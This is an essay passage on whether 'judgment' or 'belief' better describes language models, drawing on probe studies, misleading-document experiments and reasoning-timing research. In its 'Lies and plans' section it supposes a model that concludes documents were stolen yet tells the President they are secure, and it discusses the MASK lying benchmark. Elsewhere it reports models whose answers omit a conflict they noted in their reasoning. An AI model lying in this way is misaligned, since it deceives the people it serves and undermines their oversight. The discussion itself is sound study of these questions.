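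### Does judgment depend on belief?

If judging requires believing, we can't use judgment to avoid questions about belief. Ball sets out a view on which a judgment is the activation of a belief, either an existing one or one that is just forming. This explains why people who already believe something normally judge it to be true when the question comes up. It also allows that animals can judge, whereas Sosa holds that only language users can.

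On this view, nobody can judge something without believing it at least for that moment. Juliet is a counterexample if Schwitzgebel is right about her. But her case wouldn't refute the weaker claim that only something capable of having beliefs can make a judgment. Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben all have many ordinary beliefs about students, swords and bridges, so their cases don't show that something with no beliefs could make a judgment. It is also hard to explain, without mentioning belief, how taking something to be true differs from supposing it.

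One reply is that we can identify a judgment without knowing whether any lasting state came before or after it. If Ben reads the email and immediately works out a new route, we can tell when he judged the bridge would be closed and what his reason was, whatever he does the next morning. We can also distinguish his judgment from a supposition by changing the evidence. If a second email says the first was a mistake, he will drop the new route, while someone who was only supposing the bridge would be closed, as a planning exercise, could carry on.

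The reply explains how we can identify particular judgments, but it doesn't show that judging is possible without any capacity for belief. Similarly, guests can see that a wedding has taken place without knowing whether the marriage will last, but a society without marriage couldn't have weddings.

### Conditions for each use

None of the four uses requires a lasting belief. Someone who thinks that judging activates a belief would add that every use except the psychologist's requires the thinker to believe the content at the time.

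1. **Taking something to be true.** The event must happen at a particular time and have a content that can be true or false. The thinker must treat that content as true, rather than just imagining, supposing or repeating it.
2. **Settling a question for reasons.** The thinker must take an answer to be true because of reasons that bear on whether it is true, so that sufficiently different evidence would have led to a different answer. On Sosa's account, the thinker must also be trying to get the answer right through competence.
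3. **A conscious episode.** The thinker must consciously take the content to be true. It isn't enough for the words to run through their head.
4. **An estimate or rating.** The thinker must respond to a task with an answer that someone can record and compare with other answers. The answer need not match anything the thinker takes to be true.

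## Does judgment describe language models better than belief?

Chalmers reserves "belief" for standing states and calls active ones judgments. He suggests that a network would encode its beliefs in its weights and its judgments in its activations. Since researchers observe models one text at a time, they might do better to describe what they find as judgments rather than beliefs.

### The case for judgment

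When researchers record a model's answer to a prompt, or read its activations at one token, they observe a single event. To report it as a belief, they have to assume that they would get the same result in other contexts. Lampinen and colleagues show that this assumption is risky. They trained a probe on Gemma's activations for science questions, with no earlier conversation, and it cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones. After a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers, the same probe classified wrong answers as right. If the probe measured beliefs, a game had changed what Gemma believed about basic science, whereas if it recorded judgments, Gemma had judged answers differently in two contexts, and the game was the obvious cause.

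We can also identify a judgment without deciding which lasting believer it belongs to. If a model says at the start of a conversation that it has no experiences and later says that it is conscious, we can record both judgments and the text that came before each. We don't have to settle whether one believer changed its mind or a second one replaced it.

Answers that vary between contexts also look less like a defect if they are treated as judgments. A juror can reach different verdicts before and after hearing the defence without contradicting herself, whereas varying answers seem contradictory if each is supposed to report the same standing belief. Geng and colleagues study what they call belief change by comparing p(y | x, ∅), the probability that a model gives answer y to question x with no earlier text, with p(y | x, c), the probability that it gives that answer after reading or writing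 some text c. These measurements fit judgment just as well, because neither probability requires a state that lasts.

Other authors have argued for parts of this case. Chalmers drew the distinction, Goldstein and Levinstein suggested that models might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones, and Lampinen and colleagues warned that a pattern of activations may not mean the same thing throughout a conversation. The proposal to make judgment the main concept for models is an inference from their work, as is the claim that doing so avoids the question of who the believer is.

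### One question in four contexts

Suppose we ask a model what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. It was $9 an hour, and it rose to $10 a year later. We ask in three separate conversations: once with nothing else, once after a document that wrongly gives the 2015 figure as $10, and once with an instruction to reason in writing first. The results might look like this:

| Context | Answer | Probability of $9 | Probability of $10 |
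|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | $9 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| After the false document | $10 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| After written reasoning | $9 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In terms of judgment, the model reached three verdicts, and the document probably caused the one that differs. In terms of credence, the model's confidence in $9 was 0.80 at first, 0.18 after it read the document, and 0.90 after it reasoned. In terms of belief, the model believes the figure was $9, and either the document changed the model's mind for one conversation or the model repeated the document's claim without believing it.

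All three descriptions fit these results, so we need a fourth context to distinguish them. Suppose the model reads both the false document and a true one that gives the figure as $9.

If the model has a standing belief that the figure was $9, the true document agrees with that belief, so the model should usually answer $9.

The credence description gives a more exact prediction. With no document, the model's odds were 8 to 1 in favour of $9 over $10. After the false document, they were 4 to 1 in favour of $10, so the document changed the odds by a factor of 32. An equally convincing document supporting $9 should return the odds to 8 to 1 in favour of $9. The order of the documents shouldn't matter, unless it is a clue to which one is more trustworthy.

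We can't predict the model's judgment in the fourth context from the three judgments alone. We would also need a rule for how contexts lead to judgments, such as "the model sides with the document it read last".

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran nearly this experiment in *MisleadQA*. They used 959 multiple-choice questions, many of them about minimum wages, and six fairly small open-weight models with extended reasoning switched off. On questions that a model answered correctly without any document, a false document made it switch to the false answer 75.4 per cent of the time. When the models also had the true document, they chose the false answer 21.0 per cent of the time on average, but the order of the documents had a large effect. The rate was 38.1 per cent when the false document came first and 3.9 per cent when the true one did.

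The belief description fits these results fairly well, since the true document usually prevented the error. The credence description is wrong about the effect of document order. The judgment description yielded no prediction, but the results suggest that these models tend to side with the document they read first, a rule we can test on new questions. Someone who assumed that the models had settled beliefs would have had little reason to vary the order.

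Wang and colleagues also tested the models with documents that were true but irrelevant, such as one giving California's minimum wage for 2016. In a separate task, the models had to classify whether each document applied to the question. Even when a model had correctly classified a document as not applicable, it chose that document's answer 20.3 per cent of the time when answering the question. It is hard to explain why a model would use the figure if it believed that the document was about another year. Two judgments made on separate occasions needn't match, but this doesn't explain why the model didn't detect the mismatch when answering the question.

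More capable models follow misleading documents too. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five reliably answered correctly. They then added a document that argued for a plausible wrong answer. On most sets of questions, the models gave the document's answer more often than the correct one, and only about a third of their responses mentioned the conflict.

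A model that mentioned the conflict was much more likely to keep its original answer, but some responses mentioned it and gave the document's answer anyway. Calling such a response a judgment leaves open whether the model judged that the document was right or only that the user wanted the document's answer.

### When does a model reach its verdict?

If a judgment is an event, we should be able to say when it happens. In the third conversation about the minimum wage, the model might have settled on $9 before it wrote any reasoning, or it might have reached that figure through the reasoning.

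In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from the early part of their reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe on the activations, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and asked another model to read the reasoning so far and say whether it had reached an answer.

On fairly easy questions, which mostly required recall, the probe and the interrupted answers were accurate from the start, long before the written reasoning showed a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, at least in DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues say the probe reads the model's "belief", but in Chalmers's terms this is closer to a judgment, because it concerns one question in one response and can change as the model writes.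 On easy questions the model seems to judge first and write its reasons afterwards, while on hard ones the writing seems to help it reach a judgment.

A probe can also seem to detect a model's judgment when it is only detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several possible answers and looked at the activations just before a model first named a wrong candidate. In one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time. A probe trained to identify the eventual answer at the same point was right only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to chance. The eventual answer became easy to detect only just before the model wrote it.

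In another experiment, with a different model and general-knowledge questions, Han and colleagues found the reverse. The final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This fits what Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions, where their interrupted answers also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. But researchers who want to say when a model reached its verdict should first check that the probe isn't just reading the next word.

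The first conversation may also involve more reasoning than it appears to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models answered at length a third of the time even when told to show no working. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, written reasoning improved accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave when told to show no working. The gain was 16.0 points when they instead started the model's answer for it and cut it off after a few words. Anyone comparing judgments made with and without reasoning has to make sure that the model didn't reason in both cases.

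### Do models meet the conditions for judgment?

The four uses of "judgment" set different conditions, and models meet some of them more clearly than others.

1. **Taking something to be true.** Models sometimes seem to meet this condition. Many of their answers have a definite content and occur at a definite point in a text. It is harder to show that the model treats the content as true, as the opposite-day game shows. The best evidence would be an answer that changes when the evidence changes but stays the same when only the instructions or the rewards do.
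2. **Settling a question for reasons.** Models meet this condition in part. Different documents lead them to different answers, and so does removing the attribute that seems to have driven a choice between two drugs. The models that Freedman and Toni tested often named the wrong attribute, but this condition concerns what would change the answer, not whether the model can say what that is. The effect of document order counts against the models, because coming first is rarely a reason to think that a document is true. Sosa's further demand, that the thinker be trying to get the answer right through competence, depends on whether models try to do anything.
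3. **A conscious episode.** Nobody knows whether models meet this condition, and studies of prompts and probes can't settle it.
4. **An estimate or rating.** Models clearly meet this condition whenever they answer a question in a form that someone can record and compare.

The case for judgment is weakest if it relies only on the psychologist's sense of the word, because a thermometer also gives readings that people can record and compare. For judgment to rival belief, it has to mean at least taking something to be true.

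### Do models only simulate judging?

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) argue that models can match human verdicts without judging as people do. They asked six models to rate the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable, without telling them what "reliable" meant. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3, all much less capable than today's best. Each model also classified each site's political leaning and gave keywords to explain its reliability rating.

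Loru and colleagues compared these ratings with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose trained reviewers assess news sites by set criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rated about a third of them unreliable. Reliable sites on the political right were the most likely to be rated wrongly.

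Media Bias/Fact Check, a similar service, had also rated 916 of the sites. The models usually agreed with it about sites of high or low credibility, often more than 90 per cent of the time, but they differed widely over the ones in between. GPT-4o mini called 75 per cent of those unreliable.

The models explained good ratings with keywords such as "local news" and "evidence-based", and bad ones with keywords such as "misinformation", "trump" and "biden". They could also rate many sites without reading them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77.

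The comparison with people was much smaller. Fifty volunteers in Rome and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure: they chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and then gave a verdict. The volunteers rated 37 Italian news sites, but the agents could retrieve only 27. The agents recognised all the unreliable sites, but they also rated as unreliable 77 per cent of the sites that the volunteers had found reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's.

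The agents and the people both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also gave a high rank to whether a site discloses its owners, as professional fact-checkers do. People often ranked this last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

Loru and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations between words and on what they learned in training, rather than on reasoning about the case or applying standards. They use "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that results when plausible text replaces verification. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, puts this more strongly in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." He adds that models can't form or revise beliefs, or check what they write against the world.

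The political errors are good evidence of a shortcut from vocabulary to verdict, like that of an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. The web-address result is harder to interpret. It may show that GPT-4o mini made little use of the page's content. But a person who recognises a newspaper's name also has an opinion before opening it, and knowing the paper's record is a good reason for that opinion. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model a respected paper's address with an unreliable site's homepage and checking which one its verdict follows.

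There is less evidence about how people judge. Loru and colleagues didn't measure how the volunteers reached their verdicts, and they write only that people "likely" understood and analysed the content. They also cite research suggesting that people judge by tone and fluent writing. The keywords don't show how the models reached their ratings either. The models wrote them as explanations, and a model's explanation is often a poor guide to what influenced its answer.

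Even accepting all these results, one can reply that Loru and colleagues use "judgment" in a demanding sense. They expect someone who judges to apply explicit standards to the particular case, and Quattrociocchi writes of a relation between a mind and the world. The seven differences that Quattrociocchi and colleagues list between people and models set an even higher standard, which includes emotions, goals and a stake in the outcome. In this demanding sense, the models probably weren't judging, but a volunteer who went by the quality of the writing may not have been either. In the psychologist's sense, both groups clearly made judgments. The study doesn't test whether the models took the sites to be unreliable or only produced the label that usually goes with such text, which is a question about the first condition.

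### Judgment is a folk concept too

An eliminativist about belief may want to eliminate judgment as well, because people used both concepts to explain each other's behaviour long before there was a science of the mind. Chalmers takes seriously the Churchlands' complaint that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms. He thinks researchers may have to replace them with more precise categories, and perhaps "goal" and "probability" too. He doesn't mention judgment in that passage, but the complaint applies equally to it.

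Some of the arguments against belief don't apply to judgment. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that patterns of activation are too brief to be beliefs, but a judgment can be brief. Their question about Clouseau is also easier to answer if we ask only which judgments occurred.

Other arguments about belief apply fully to judgment. Stich's point that we describe people's mental states by comparing them with our own is just as true of judgments. If a model outputs "McKinley was assassinated" but has almost no other information about assassination, it is no clearer what it judges than what it believes. Churchland suspected that sentences capture only a small part of what happens in a network, and this applies to judgments too, because we also report them in sentences.

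Judgment also has to pass the tests for keeping a construct. Different measures of a single verdict should agree, and they don't always. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini and two open-weight models often mentioned in their reasoning that a document conflicted with their prior knowledge, then left this out of their answers. In Geng and colleagues' debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of action in 40.0 per cent of cases, more often than it changed its stated position. Since the researchers measured statements and actions with separate prompts, a defender of judgment can say that these were different verdicts, but if they say this about every mismatch, no mismatch can count as evidence against the concept.

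### Why the verdicts agree

A model that answers $9 in a quiz will probably give the same answer in French, and will use that figure to calculate someone's back pay. Listing these judgments doesn't explain why they agree. The obvious explanation is that something lasting produces all three, which is what belief was supposed to do. Some philosophers hold that believing something is just having the power to judge it true. On that view, a researcher who explains a model's judgments by a stable tendency to make them is explaining them by belief.

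For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a latent belief, a single number that predicted a capable model's answers to many questions about that case. This supports the use of "belief" but does not settle the matter, because the model had only just read about the patient, game or experiment in question. Unlike Harry, who has thought for years that plaid ties are hideous, no model had thought anything about this patient's kidneys before the prompt described them.

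Philosophers distinguish between already having a belief and being disposed to form one when the question comes up. You have probably never considered whether there are more than nine bakeries in Paris, but you would say yes at once. The number that Smolin and Wilder inferred looks more like such a disposition. In their main experiment, a model read the patient's profile again with each question, so the number summarises how it tended to judge that profile. When the model reasoned first, the number also reflected something that formed during the reasoning and lasted at least until the model answered.

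The tendency must still have a lasting basis, which could include more general standing beliefs. A model might judge many patients alike because it believes that high blood pressure often damages the kidneys. Researchers could test this by training a model to hold that blood pressure has no such effect. If its verdicts then changed only for patients with high blood pressure, and its advice about diet and medicines changed to match, a general belief would explain the judgments better than a separate tendency for each patient.

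### Lies and plans

The usual definition of lying requires a belief, but some lies seem to require only a judgment. Suppose a model concludes in its written reasoning that someone has stolen the President's documents, then tells the President that they are secure. Because the model asserted the opposite of what it had just concluded, we can call this lying, or something very close to it, without deciding what it will hold true tomorrow.

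MASK, by contrast, compares an answer the model gives in a neutral context with one it gives under pressure, so the comparison shows a lie only if the model held the same thing true in both contexts. If all we have is the two judgments, the pressure may have changed the model's verdict, as the false document about the minimum wage did. To show that the model lied, we have to show that the neutral verdict, or some trace of it, was still there when the model answered under pressure.

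Plans raise the same difficulty over a longer time. Suppose a coding agent concludes at nine o'clock that a fault is in the database code and is still rewriting that code at noon. It may be reaching the same verdict at every step because it rereads its earlier conclusion in its context window. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence that states the conclusion. If the agent then searched for the fault again, the sentence had kept it working on the database code, as a belief would. If it carried on, it must have been relying on something else, such as the half-finished repair. In either case, three hours of work is easier to explain by something that lasts than by a series of matching verdicts.

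Schwitzgebel needed the concepts of both judgment and belief to describe Ben, the driver who forgot about the closed bridge. We also need both to describe an agent that reads a correction, acknowledges it, and goes back to the old database address an hour later. With only the concept of judgment, we could say that the agent judged correctly and then wrongly, but not that the correction failed to change what it believed.

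### Choosing a concept

A researcher who asks each question once, or reads a probe at one token, has evidence of a judgment and should call it that. Judgment is also the better concept for studying how a document, an instruction or reasoning changes a model's answer. Belief requires more evidence, which is worth gathering when the research is about something that lasts, such as an implanted fact or an agent's work over several hours. Studies of bets and forecasts need credence, because a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how confident the model is. Quasi-belief suits people who want to predict a chatbot's behaviour without first agreeing on a theory of mind, and tacit knowledge suits those looking inside a network for the mechanism that handles a fact.

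| Concept | What researchers measure | What it predicts | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Whether a model relies on a claim across many questions, tasks and conversations | Answers and actions in new contexts | A state or tendency that lasts, and a decision about who or what has it |
| Credence | The probability that best fits a model's stated odds, bets and decisions | How its choices shift as the payoffs or the evidence change | Enough consistency for one number to fit, and a way to tell confidence from choice of words |
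| Judgment | A verdict in one context, from an answer or from activations | Little about other contexts, without a rule that links contexts to verdicts | A content that the model takes to be true at a given time, and perhaps a general capacity for belief |
| Quasi-belief | Whether behaviour is interpretable as believing something | The same as belief, wherever the behaviour is consistent | Consistent behaviour, but not a mind |
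| Tacit knowledge | Whether one internal mechanism handles all the inputs about a fact | Which answers will change together when someone alters the mechanism | Meaningful inputs and outputs, and access to the inside of the network |
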